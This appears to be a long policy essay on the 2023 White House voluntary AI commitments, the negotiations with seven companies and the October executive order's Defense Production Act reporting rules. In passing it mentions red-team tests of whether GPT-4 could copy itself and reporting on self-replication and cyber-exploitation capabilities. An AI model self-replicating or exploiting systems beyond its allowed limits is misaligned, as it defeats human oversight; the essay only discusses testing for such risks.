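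AI experts outside the government shared much of this ignorance. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examined how far AI experts could check a system against regulatory requirements. Using two checklists for government purchases of AI, it separated what experts could already do from what would take new technical work or help from other disciplines. Anthropic, one of the seven companies, complained that spring about a "lack of available measurement techniques" and said that harmful behavior might appear only after release. Prabhakar compared AI with medicine before clinical trials, when a powder "might make you better or it might kill you". A government full of AI experts would have faced the same problem, though it might have started working on it earlier.

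Setting a pass mark for the new models would have required a value judgment as well as scientific evidence. Almost any informative tool helps a would-be attacker slightly, so someone has to decide how much extra risk is acceptable in return for the benefits. The July commitments set no such limit, even for risks involving weapons.

The government had few people who might have run a test. In *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), Anthropic asked Congress in April for 22 more positions and estimated that they would double the staff working on NIST's AI programs. That implies a team of roughly 20 people. Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024) put the agency's total staff at about 3,400. Anthropic took its numbers from NIST's budget documents and warned that they were approximate. The company had an interest in the subject, since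 it was proposing a voluntary testing service for developers like itself, but a company hoping for good government tests had no obvious reason to understate the staff available to run them.

The administration created the AI Safety Institute to do this sort of testing only after the October order. NIST as a whole lost more than 700 positions between January 2025 and early 2026, according to CyberScoop (2026).

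All this is convincing evidence that the government could not have run a licensing system for frontier models in mid-2023. But it could have required companies to test their models by whatever method they had and send it the results. Such a rule needs a definition of the models it covers and people to read the reports, but no official test or pass mark. In October the administration used the Defense Production Act to require leading developers to share test results, before NIST had written the standards requested in the same executive order. A lack of tests was therefore probably not the reason the July announcement left out that requirement.

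### The expertise that was already there

The government also understood more than the stories about first-grade explanations and dog pictures suggest. Prabhakar had a doctorate in applied physics and had run both NIST and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Ben Buchanan, who later spoke publicly about how much the government understood, had worked in the White House since 2021, after studying how AI and cybersecurity affect relations between states as a professor at Georgetown. He became the White House's special adviser on AI in June 2023, a month before the announcement.

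NIST had tested AI as well as written guidance such as its January 2023 risk framework. It had long run a program that compared facial recognition systems from different vendors, and Anthropic presented this program in its proposal as a model for testing chatbots. Facial recognition systems are much easier to score than chatbots, because they either match the right face or don't. But NIST knew how to build a shared test and get companies to submit products to it.

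The Energy Department had far more people. Turk told the senators that its national laboratories employed over 70,000 scientists, engineers, researchers and support staff and that the department ran four of the world's ten fastest publicly tested supercomputers. The department's access to secret information also gave it an advantage over any AI company in tests involving weapons. Turk pointed out that companies can't be fully aware of some threats because the information belongs to the intelligence agencies.

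Most of those 70,000 people did not work on language models. At the same hearing, Rick Stevens, a senior scientist at Argonne, one of the laboratories, said that leading AI research groups had around 1,000 researchers and developers working on a small number of systems (Stevens, 2023, *Testimony of Rick Stevens*). He thought the department could develop technical methods of risk assessment and make them available to regulators. Stevens had a strong reason to make the laboratories sound capable, because he was asking for a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but he still described these methods as something for the future.

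The government's knowledge was therefore scattered and incomplete, and until ChatGPT few senior people had been asking for it. Several people who had advised the White House told Diamond they had worried that it was paying too little attention to AI. In June, officials also still didn't know how well existing law covered AI, a legal question that more machine learning engineers would not have helped them answer. A senior official told Diamond that they were compiling an inventory of existing regulations that could apply to AI and looking for gaps.

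### Making companies pay for outside tests

A government that can't test a product itself can require the manufacturer to pay someone who can. Publicly traded American companies pay outside accountants to audit their books, and drug makers pay for the clinical trials of their own products. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021) examined the role of audits in the European Union's proposed AI law and noted that audits have long been used in security and financial accounting.

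*Regulatory Markets*, an April 2023 proposal for governing AI, would have the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to develop the technical requirements for reaching them. Officials would evaluate these regulators before licensing them and audit their results afterwards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) favors making developers identify adequate safety practices themselves, partly because they know much more than regulators. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

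These arrangements reduce the expertise a government needs, but it still needs some. Someone has to write the accounting standards that auditors use, and the Food and Drug Administration employs scientists to review drug trials. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), published the same month as the commitments, warned that regulators without enough expertise are more vulnerable to capture, meaning they end up serving the industry they oversee. It also warned against rushing. In biology, an outside tester would have needed access to unreleased models, as well as specialists who could be trusted with dangerous knowledge, and the government would have had to judge who qualified.

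The White House accepted the idea of outside testing, since the companies promised to let independent experts red-team their models, but it didn't require such testing. Requiring it would have taken a power to compel companies, which experts can't supply.

### Vague promises and voluntary ones

The government's limited expertise explains why the commitments were vague better than it explains why they were voluntary. The July text lists dangers such as biological weapons but gives no method for measuring them, no score that would count as alarming and no consequence for reaching it. Without a reliable test, officials could hardly have supplied these details. The companies may also have preferred to leave them out, and the text alone doesn't show which reason mattered more.

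The other promises are a better check on whether the administration chose voluntary commitments because it lacked technical knowledge. A government doesn't need a test for bioweapons knowledge to require a company to restrict access to its model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws or publish a report with each new model. Governments had been writing information security rules for decades, and NIST had written many of the standards behind them. If a lack of technical knowledge had prevented binding rules, one would expect the administration to have imposed rules on these easier subjects and accepted promises only on the hard ones, but in July 2023 it accepted promises on all of them.

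## May to July 2023: the negotiation, the hurry and the companies' interests

After its first meeting with the heads of the leading AI companies, the White House took eleven weeks to produce a text that seven companies would sign. Neither side published its drafts, so most of the evidence about the bargaining comes from officials and the reporters they talked to.

### The meeting of 4 May

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent Alphabet, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The White House readout (2023) lists nine other officials, among them Zients, Reed, Prabhakar, the commerce secretary and the White House counsel. They discussed how open the companies were about their systems, how to check that a system is safe, and how to protect systems from attackers.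 The July text has three matching headings (trust, safety and security), so its outline existed before the drafting began.

Accounts differ on what the officials asked for next. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, POLITICO's profile of Reed, they told the four executives to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern the industry. But Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said on a Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that Biden and Harris had brought the executives in to talk about the need for voluntary commitments. If POLITICO's account is right, the companies may have persuaded the White House to accept promises instead of rules, whereas Buchanan's account would mean that the White House had chosen a voluntary approach before the bargaining started.

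Statements from the time fit Buchanan's account better. On a press call the evening before the meeting, a reporter asked an official whether the administration trusted these companies after what had happened with social media. According to the White House transcript, she avoided a yes or no, saying that many of the companies had spoken of their responsibilities and that officials wanted to discuss "how they're going to fulfill those pledges". Another reporter asked whether the meeting was a prelude to a push for legislation. She replied that Biden had been clear about the need for Congress to act, then returned to the companies' duties.

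After the meeting, Harris (2023), in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, described "potential new regulations" and new legislation as the administration's task. She expected "follow through and follow up in the weeks to come" from the companies. By 20 June, the administration's explicit goal was to get commitments from private companies, as Boak reported in *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs to debate the future* (2023).

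So the White House probably wanted promises from the start and saw rules as something to add later. But it left much of the promises' content to the companies, whose leaders Biden had asked for guidance at the meeting, according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*.

### From four companies to seven

Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document setting out what they might agree to. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) attributed the outcome to "months of behind-the-scenes lobbying". Its only example is Biden and Harris warning the executives in May that their products had to be safe, so the article doesn't show that the companies softened the text.

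By July Amazon, Meta and Inflection, a young company with its own chatbot, had joined the original four. It is unclear why the White House chose these three rather than Hugging Face, Nvidia and Stability AI, which seemed more obvious candidates. In May the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) had named those companies, but not Amazon, Meta or Inflection, among seven developers that agreed to let hackers test their models at the DEF CON convention. Nvidia and Stability signed the commitments in September, but Hugging Face, which hosts openly published models, never did.

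Adding companies made the announcement more impressive but probably weakened the text, because each new signatory could refuse a clause. A New York Times report, republished in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, described the agreed rules as largely "the lowest common denominator". The lack of a clause on publishing model weights fits that description, since no such clause could have suited both Meta and most of the other companies.

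The White House also consulted 20 other governments before the announcement, according to Bloomberg Government. Those consultations must have taken up some of the eleven weeks, and they suggest that officials had foreign as well as American audiences in mind.

Former President Barack Obama also played a part, though how large a part is uncertain. In early November 2023, just after Biden signed the executive order, NBC News reported his involvement, and other outlets then confirmed it with aides to both men. According to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House's AI approach* (2023), Biden asked for Obama's help in June, in a phone call and then over lunch. Obama then joined several conversations with Zients, Reed and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. The article credits him with "a key role" in the companies' agreement to test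 models before release.

An Obama aide told Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, that Obama had met industry leaders and pressed them on national security, bias and discrimination. These accounts come from people with a reason to be generous to him, in a week when the White House was celebrating, and none of them credits him with a particular clause. He can't have been the source of the promise on testing, since officials and executives had discussed safety evaluation on 4 May, a month before Biden asked for his help. More likely he helped persuade executives to accept what Reed's office was already asking for. If so, the White House was putting some effort into getting signatures, which would hardly have been necessary if the companies had written the text to please themselves.

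### Seventy-eight days

Some critics called the commitments toothless. According to the POLITICO profile, administration officials answered that this was what was possible in a month. The month may have been the companies' deadline for sending ideas, but officials had 78 days between the meeting and the announcement, more than twice as long, to produce the final text.

Even 78 days is very short for a federal rule. Under a 1993 presidential order, agencies should in most cases give the public at least 60 days to comment on a proposed rule. A final rule with large economic effects cannot normally take effect until 60 days after publication. Those two periods total 120 days, not counting the time needed to draft the proposal, get it through White House review and respond to the comments. An agency can skip some steps if it shows good cause, such as an emergency, but it may then have to defend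 doing so in court.

Legislation has no fixed timetable, and recent efforts had been slow. The federal privacy bill had not advanced in the six months after it cleared committee. The European Union had been working on its AI law since 2021 and still had only a draft in June 2023. Bloomberg Government reported that European leaders, though far ahead of Congress, also accepted that they would need voluntary commitments until their law was in force. This is good evidence for the speed explanation, because European leaders didn't share Washington's gridlock.

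Reed knew that a legislature could move much faster. In 2018, while advising the nonprofit Common Sense Media, he helped write California's privacy law. A property developer had paid for a ballot initiative that would have let voters impose privacy rules directly, and lawmakers wanted a bill that he would accept and that the technology companies would not try to kill. Reed worked out that Apple might be willing to negotiate, which made a deal possible. The governor signed the law on 28 June 2018, at almost the last possible moment. The companies had reason to accept binding rules quickly, because voters might otherwise have imposed rules the companies liked less. In May 2023 they faced no comparable threat at the federal level.

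The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was also voluntary, but it took months to get through the White House's own approvals. The commitments went faster partly because few people had to agree to them and partly because the chief of staff was pushing. Buchanan recalled Biden, Zients and others saying early on that at "typical government speed" they would be "left in the dust".

Landers and Barr quoted Zients as saying that Biden had told his team to move fast, but in the same article an unnamed White House official said that Biden had told his advisers to take the time they needed. Both accounts can be true if Biden wanted the commitments quickly but allowed more time for the executive order, which followed 101 days later.

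Speed is a good explanation of why promises came first, because no new binding rule could have been in force by 21 July unless it rested on a power the president already held.

### What could not wait

Moving quickly was worth the drawbacks only if a delay would have allowed some harm. Yet the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released. They therefore didn't cover Claude 2, which Anthropic released on 11 July, ten days before the announcement, or Llama 2, whose weights Meta published on 18 July. If officials feared the next big release, they still let these two happen without model-specific promises.

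A promise about future models can still be urgent, because companies do most of their safety testing before release. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it to the public, so a promise meant to shape a model due in early 2024 had to be in place by about the summer of 2023. The next major image generator came even sooner. In October 2023 OpenAI released DALL-E 3, the successor to DALL-E 2, which the commitments list as an example of the existing frontier. The commitments therefore covered at least one important product before the executive order was ready.

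Officials talked more about social media than about any coming model. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology had told Reed that society "lost" its first battle with AI, against the algorithms that choose what people see on Facebook and TikTok. Reed believed that few people had foreseen the effects of social media early enough to act. Everyone could see that AI would matter, he thought, but the chance to act was shrinking. "It's about time that policymakers try to keep up," he said. On this view, officials had to hurry because the companies were still forming their habits and the public was still paying attention, whether or not a new model was due soon.

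Reed and Biden thought the trouble with social media was partly that government had acted late and partly that the companies never faced legal consequences. In 2020 Reed and Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, published an essay calling for Congress to repeal and replace Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Reed said Biden had never liked this immunity either. The July commitments came early but created no legal consequences of their own.

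### What the companies asked for in public

On 16 May, twelve days after the White House meeting, Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive, and Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). When Senator John Kennedy asked how he would regulate AI, Altman proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He added that the agency should be able to take a license away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*.

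Altman also gave the senators more detailed ideas, which SiliconANGLE (2023) summarized. Developers would have to meet safety requirements, including testing models internally and externally before release and publishing the results. He said the government should consider a combination of licensing and registration for models above some threshold, and that companies should have incentives to comply.

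The senators were delighted. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". But Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, which quotes Blumenthal, argued that the licensing plan "isn't ready for prime time".

Microsoft backed about as much regulation. On the day of the White House announcement, its president, Brad Smith, said the company supported a licensing regime, a national registry of high-risk systems and "know-your-customer" requirements, which would make sellers check who uses their most powerful models.

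So at least two of the seven signatories had publicly asked for more than they promised in the commitments. That fits poorly with the simplest version of the company-preference explanation, that the companies wanted to avoid binding rules and the White House gave way.

These requests may also have been self-interested, since licensing can protect the companies that already have licenses. On 21 July the Associated Press reported, in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I.* (2023), that some experts and smaller competitors feared the cost of compliance could squeeze out everyone except rich early movers such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Asking for licensing also made executives look responsible and carried little risk, because only Congress could create the system and it showed no sign of doing so soon.

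The July text gives some support to the cynical reading. Testing before release and publishing the results, which Altman had recommended in May, both became promises, but neither the license nor anything like it did. Without any law, the seven companies could have promised to register their strongest models with the government or to release none without an outside expert's approval.

A company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to follow it alone, because it would lose ground to competitors that didn't. That worry was smaller than usual here, because the seven companies were acting together and included most of the leading American developers.

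Altman sounded quite different in May 2025, when he told senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). This is only weak evidence about what he wanted in 2023, because the president, the competition and the mood in Congress had all changed, but it does suggest that his support for licensing depended on circumstances.

Voluntary commitments had several advantages over licensing for the companies. The New York Times saw them as a way for the companies to forestall or shape regulation and to show that they were taking the risks seriously. Ee and O'Brien noted that the White House's endorsement of information sharing could ease a concern among researchers that antitrust law might stop competitors from cooperating on safety. The companies could also decide for themselves what most of the wording required.

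### The eight promises and earlier practice

Experts told The New York Times that the companies' practices already reflected the promises. Bloomberg Government wrote that the package "formalizes and expands" some measures already under way. Bloomberg Government's description is more accurate, though some promises expanded existing practice much more than others.

The first promise was to have insiders and outsiders red-team new models, which the most careful developers already did. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 says that more than 50 outside experts had tried to make the model misbehave, and that one group had tested whether it could copy itself. The July text includes both kinds of test. The promise extended them to all seven companies, some of which had published much less about their testing, but it covered only major public releases of models beyond the existing frontier.

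The second promise, to share information about dangers, required something newer. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and common standards. The four had presumably planned it while the White House was drafting the commitments, since five days is too short to set up such a body. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not founding members.

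The companies already had an interest in keeping the third promise, to protect model weights, because the weights are among their most valuable property. But that interest had not prevented security failures at Meta and Microsoft. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers. Microsoft spent the week before the announcement dealing with a hack of American officials' email, organized by the Chinese government, in which the attackers had somehow obtained one of Microsoft's secret keys. The promise covers limits on access, a program to detect insider threats and an "appropriately secure environment", but it sets no standard for judging whether a company's environment is secure enough.

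The fourth promise was to reward outsiders who find flaws. OpenAI had started a bug bounty program in April 2023, but it paid for ordinary security holes and excluded cases where someone prompted the model to produce harmful content. The July text goes further by including "unsafe behaviors" among the weaknesses outsiders should report. It also allows a company to comply by adding its AI systems to an existing bounty program.

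Watermarking, the fifth promise, was the most demanding for the companies. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes all the other commitments as relatively easy to fulfill. The drafters limited the watermarking promise to systems introduced after a company has developed its watermark, so a company that is slow to develop one does not have to mark anything until it does. They also exempted content that people can easily recognize as artificial, such as the standard voice of an AI assistant.

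The sixth promise was to publish a report with each major model, which was already common practice among the leading developers. Buchanan credited the idea to civil society groups, which had been asking for such reports for some time. A company can leave out the results of tests for dangerous capabilities if it thinks publishing them would be irresponsible. This is sensible when the results would help someone build a weapon, but the company alone decides which results to withhold.

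The last two promises changed little. The seventh covered research on bias and other harms to society, which the companies already published. The eighth covered applying AI to medicine and climate change, which they would have done without the president's encouragement.

By this count, most of the signatories did not yet have what they promised on information sharing and watermarking. The promises on red-teaming, bounties and reports extended the practices of the more careful companies to the rest. The other three mostly described what the companies wanted to do anyway. An official was right that the text departed from the status quo "in some cases", though in most cases the departure was small.

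### What the text left out

The commitments don't require companies to get a license, accept liability for harm, disclose what data their models learned from or get outside approval for a release. Bloomberg Government noted that the companies had to report risks such as bias but not to eliminate them. Jobs, which officials had listed among their concerns in May, appear only in a line about helping students and workers to "prosper from the benefits of AI".

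The commitments included no licensing requirement or liability rules, but their absence is weak evidence of who got their way. Both would have required legislation or court decisions, so the White House could not have put them in a list of promises even if the companies had been willing.

Training data is a better test, because a company can publish a description of the data it used without waiting for a law to pass. Describing a dataset takes less expertise than testing for bioweapons knowledge, and adding a clause about it would not have taken long. Officials had also heard of the issue. When a reporter asked about intellectual property on the press call before the May meeting, the official answered that it was "very much part of" the discussions. The July text mentions intellectual property only in a passage on companies guarding their own.

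The companies' interests are a good explanation for why the commitments didn't include disclosure of training data, while lack of authority, gridlock, haste and ignorance are poor ones. OpenAI had refused to describe GPT-4's training data in its March report, citing competition and safety. By July, authors were suing both OpenAI and Meta for training models on their books, and a detailed description could have helped their case. But there is no evidence that the White House asked for disclosure. Officials may have wanted to leave copyright to the courts, or may have cared more about weapons and cyberattacks. The commitments avoided a subject that could have hurt the companies, but this doesn't show that the companies had it removed.

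### Did the industry and its funders shape the policy?

Some critics go further and argue that the industry influenced the administration from within. The most detailed version of this argument is the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

Jason Matheny brought Buchanan into government under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank where Buchanan also worked. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it each month. CSET received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation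 funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2021 Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first large funding round.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected to such arrangements in letters to federal agencies in 2024. He argued that large AI companies were in effect influencing the administration's policy "from the inside" to hold back competitors, and he named Moskovitz.

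Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He said both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper itself added that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a shared funder doesn't prove that anyone took instructions.

The records show a connection between Buchanan's former employer and an investor in one of the seven companies, but they don't show that it led to the voluntary commitments. The newspaper connects Anthropic's wishes with the restriction on selling advanced chips to China, not with the commitments. Buchanan became special adviser on AI only in June 2023, after the meeting with the executives, and according to the published accounts, Reed's office was in charge of the text. It is also hard to see how Anthropic gained an advantage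 over competitors that made the same promises.

Other companies had more direct access. On 19 June, during the drafting, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, hosted a fundraiser for Biden's re-election campaign, as Boak reported. Nothing connects the event to any wording in the text, but it is a fair reason for suspicion because Microsoft was negotiating with the administration at the time.

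Reed's own ties, by contrast, were to the industry's critics. He had worked for Steyer's organization, which campaigns against the large social media companies, and had helped to set up the Center for Humane Technology. Biden met both Steyer and Tristan Harris the day after Scott's fundraiser. When the commitments came out, Steyer argued from history that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge". Reed, who was in charge of the text, had gone ahead despite his former employer's distrust of such agreements. His decision is easier to explain if he thought he could get nothing better that summer than if the industry had won him over.

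The White House's dependence on the companies explains more of the outcome than hidden influence does. The administration wanted signatures from companies that were free to walk away and that understood AI better than it did. Such a negotiation could end close to the companies' existing practices without anyone planting an adviser.

### The case for promises that can change

Supporters of the commitments had a more positive argument, that promises can keep up with the technology. On the day of the announcement, Zients called AI "a moving target" and said officials would have to "figure out the next round of commitments as the technologies change". Smith credited the White House with "moving quickly", and Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, thought the promises could be a model for other governments.

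This argument is serious because a statute written in the spring of 2023 might have defined the dangerous models by some feature that mattered less a year later, and Congress would have had to amend it. Within two months of the first commitments, the White House had a second version ready for eight more companies to sign, with a new definition of the models covered. An agency would have struggled to amend a rule in that time.

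That revision also shows the weakness of the method. It made the red-teaming promise subject to the companies' contracts, and so easier to escape. The White House could update the text as often as it liked, but only in ways the next signatories would accept.

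## October 2023: what existing law allowed once the White House used it

In October 2022, nine months before the voluntary commitments, the Biden administration imposed binding, highly technical rules that restricted American technology companies' sales of advanced computer chips to China. Congress had already given the government clear power over exports, so the rules are a good example of how these officials acted when they had statutory authority.

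### The chip rules of 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export licensing system. On 7 October 2022 the bureau restricted exports of advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make high-end chips for military uses.

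The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) was an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before considering public comments. The bureau applied the equipment restrictions the day it issued the rule, and five days later it restricted Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories.

The bureau could act even faster. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal survey from 2024, describes a letter the bureau sent to the chip designer Nvidia on 26 August 2022, which required a license to export certain chips to China and Russia, effective immediately. After the October rule, Nvidia modified its leading chips to comply and sold the new versions to China. A year later the bureau restricted those too. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip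 to get around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

So these officials were willing to write detailed technical rules and impose them on a powerful company, which is evidence against the idea that they feared regulating technology in general. But chips were easier to regulate than frontier models, because an engineer can measure a chip's speed, while in 2023 nobody had a reliable way to measure how much a chatbot would help someone make a pathogen.

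Export law was also poorly suited to requiring what companies had promised in July 2023. The bureau can require a license to send unpublished software abroad, and in January 2025 it extended its controls to the weights of certain advanced models. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding that rule, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). But export rules generally exempt software that anyone can download, and in the 1990s courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software for violating free speech. Requiring a license to export a model also does not make a company test it before offering it to Americans, so the White House needed a different statute for that.

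### How the October order made companies report

The October 2023 order relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Section 705 lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Biden did not use the act's best-known power on AI, which lets the president put defense orders ahead of a manufacturer's other business. A 2012 order had already delegated the section 705 power to the Commerce Department, which had passed it on to the Bureau of Industry and Security, so the office that wrote the chip rules also ran the AI reports.

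The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make weapons (Federal Register, 2023). Officials could not yet test reliably for such risks, so the order set a temporary threshold based on computing power. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

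The order also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable. Real training runs are slower, but the owner of such a cluster could still train a reportable model within weeks or months.

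Companies above the model threshold had to tell the government three things:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done about the results

Until NIST issued guidance on testing, companies had to report any tests they had run related to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using tools to influence real or virtual events, or self-replication. This list closely resembles the dangers listed in the July commitments, so some of the drafting was done during the negotiations with the companies.

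The order gave Commerce 90 days to impose these requirements. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to report on large future models.

A separate part of the order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report foreign customers who train large models. This part relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. President Obama had declared one over cyberattacks in 2015, and Biden's message to Congress, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, described those attacks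 as a continuing threat. By October, officials had found a separate law for each of two groups of companies.

### The reporting rule that Commerce proposed in 2024

The January survey recorded the industry's activities at one moment, so on 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent rule to keep the information current. The proposal was published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

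Every quarter, a company would have had to tell the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations that it had carried out or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions. A company that stopped this kind of work would have had to confirm that for seven more quarters. A company that failed to comply would have risked civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*.

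The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering its survey would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. It acknowledged that the threshold was higher than the computing power behind "all or virtually all models in use". Like the July commitments, the reporting requirement therefore applied mostly to future models.

The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment on the proposal, which was meant to carry out Biden's order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

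### What the government could and could not compel

Section 705 let the government demand information, but the October order did not let Commerce reject a new model or delay its release, even if the company reported that the model gave good advice on growing a pathogen. Officials could warn the company, prepare defenses or ask Congress for help.

The order did not clearly require companies to run any tests either. Before NIST issued its guidance, a company had to report the results of "any" relevant red-teaming it had conducted, so a company that had done none could truthfully say so. Companies may still have run tests to avoid the embarrassment of giving that answer.

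The reports did not inform the public either. The Defense Production Act bars the government from disclosing what it collects under section 705 unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. The October order therefore could not replace the July promise to publish a report with each major model. Buchanan later acknowledged to the Washington AI Network that the government could not compel public disclosure.

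Other sections of the act grant stronger powers. One lets the government allocate scarce materials, so in theory it could restrict advanced chips to developers that met safety conditions. The Institute for Law & AI thought this unlikely because it would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of a power that no president had used since the Cold War. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, found that even forcing a company to submit a model for government vetting did not fit neatly into any part of the act.

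### Did the order stretch a wartime law?

Critics argued that even the demand for information went too far. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) quoted Republican Senator Mike Rounds as saying, "There's not a national emergency" on AI. In Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023), Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House committee that had worked on the privacy bill, said Biden was inconsistent in using the act on AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes led twenty states in a letter arguing that the act lets a president order the production of military materials but not supervise the development of a new technology.

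At a March 2024 hearing, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, argued against using the Defense Production Act to make AI companies file reports (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). He said the act exists to protect the supply of goods needed for defense, the United States led the world in supplying AI, and requiring reports would not produce more of it. He also said the act could not replace the normal legislative process, especially while Congress was considering 28 bills on AI.

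Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, also argued from the text of section 705. The section lets the president collect information needed to administer the act, so she reasoned that this power is limited to the act's purpose of securing goods and services for national defense. She conceded that the section's broad wording made Biden's claim plausible, but she thought the order's concerns about bias, jobs and ethics had too little to do with defense.

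These arguments would be stronger against an order to build something, or to stop building it, than against a questionnaire. Section 705 explicitly covers studies of what industry can do for national defense, and it does not require a declared emergency. The Institute for Law & AI called the public arguments about production and emergencies "legally dubious". CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* explains that the act contains many separate powers, some of them narrow, although people often think of it as a power to take over industry.

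In its 2024 proposal, the bureau also gave a defense reason for each kind of information. It said makers of aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. The government also needed to prepare for enemies using the same models to make weapons. These reasons don't depend on the order's passages about bias or jobs, which Mehra criticized.

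At the March hearing, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave the critics a different answer, saying Biden had used the act because Congress had not passed anything. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, agreed, and complained that the current Congress had enacted only 31 laws, half of them to name post offices. This defense is good politically but weak legally, because a president does not gain powers when Congress is slow. It is also evidence that some Democrats saw gridlock as the reason for using an old law in a new way.

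The critics' strongest argument was that the reports had no end date. Earlier surveys under section 705 described an industry at one moment, and the bureau had last surveyed AI in 1994. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had objected that even ordinary peacetime surveys would intrude on American businesses. The January 2024 survey was therefore fairly easy to defend legally, while indefinite quarterly reports were more open to challenge. No company had sued by July 2024, when the Institute for Law & AI finished its review, and Trump rescinded the order six months later.

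### One promise under three laws

The first of the July 2023 commitments covered red-teaming by outside experts as well as staff. It would have applied if one of the seven companies had finished a model stronger than GPT-4 that month and planned to release it in the autumn without outside testing. Without that commitment, the government could have turned to the Defense Production Act, consumer law or its own purchasing.

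Under the Defense Production Act, Commerce could have asked a company whether outsiders had tested its model and what they had found. The company could have answered that no outsider had tested it and released it anyway. Officials would have known this before the release, and a call from the White House might have changed the company's mind, but officials could not normally have told the public.

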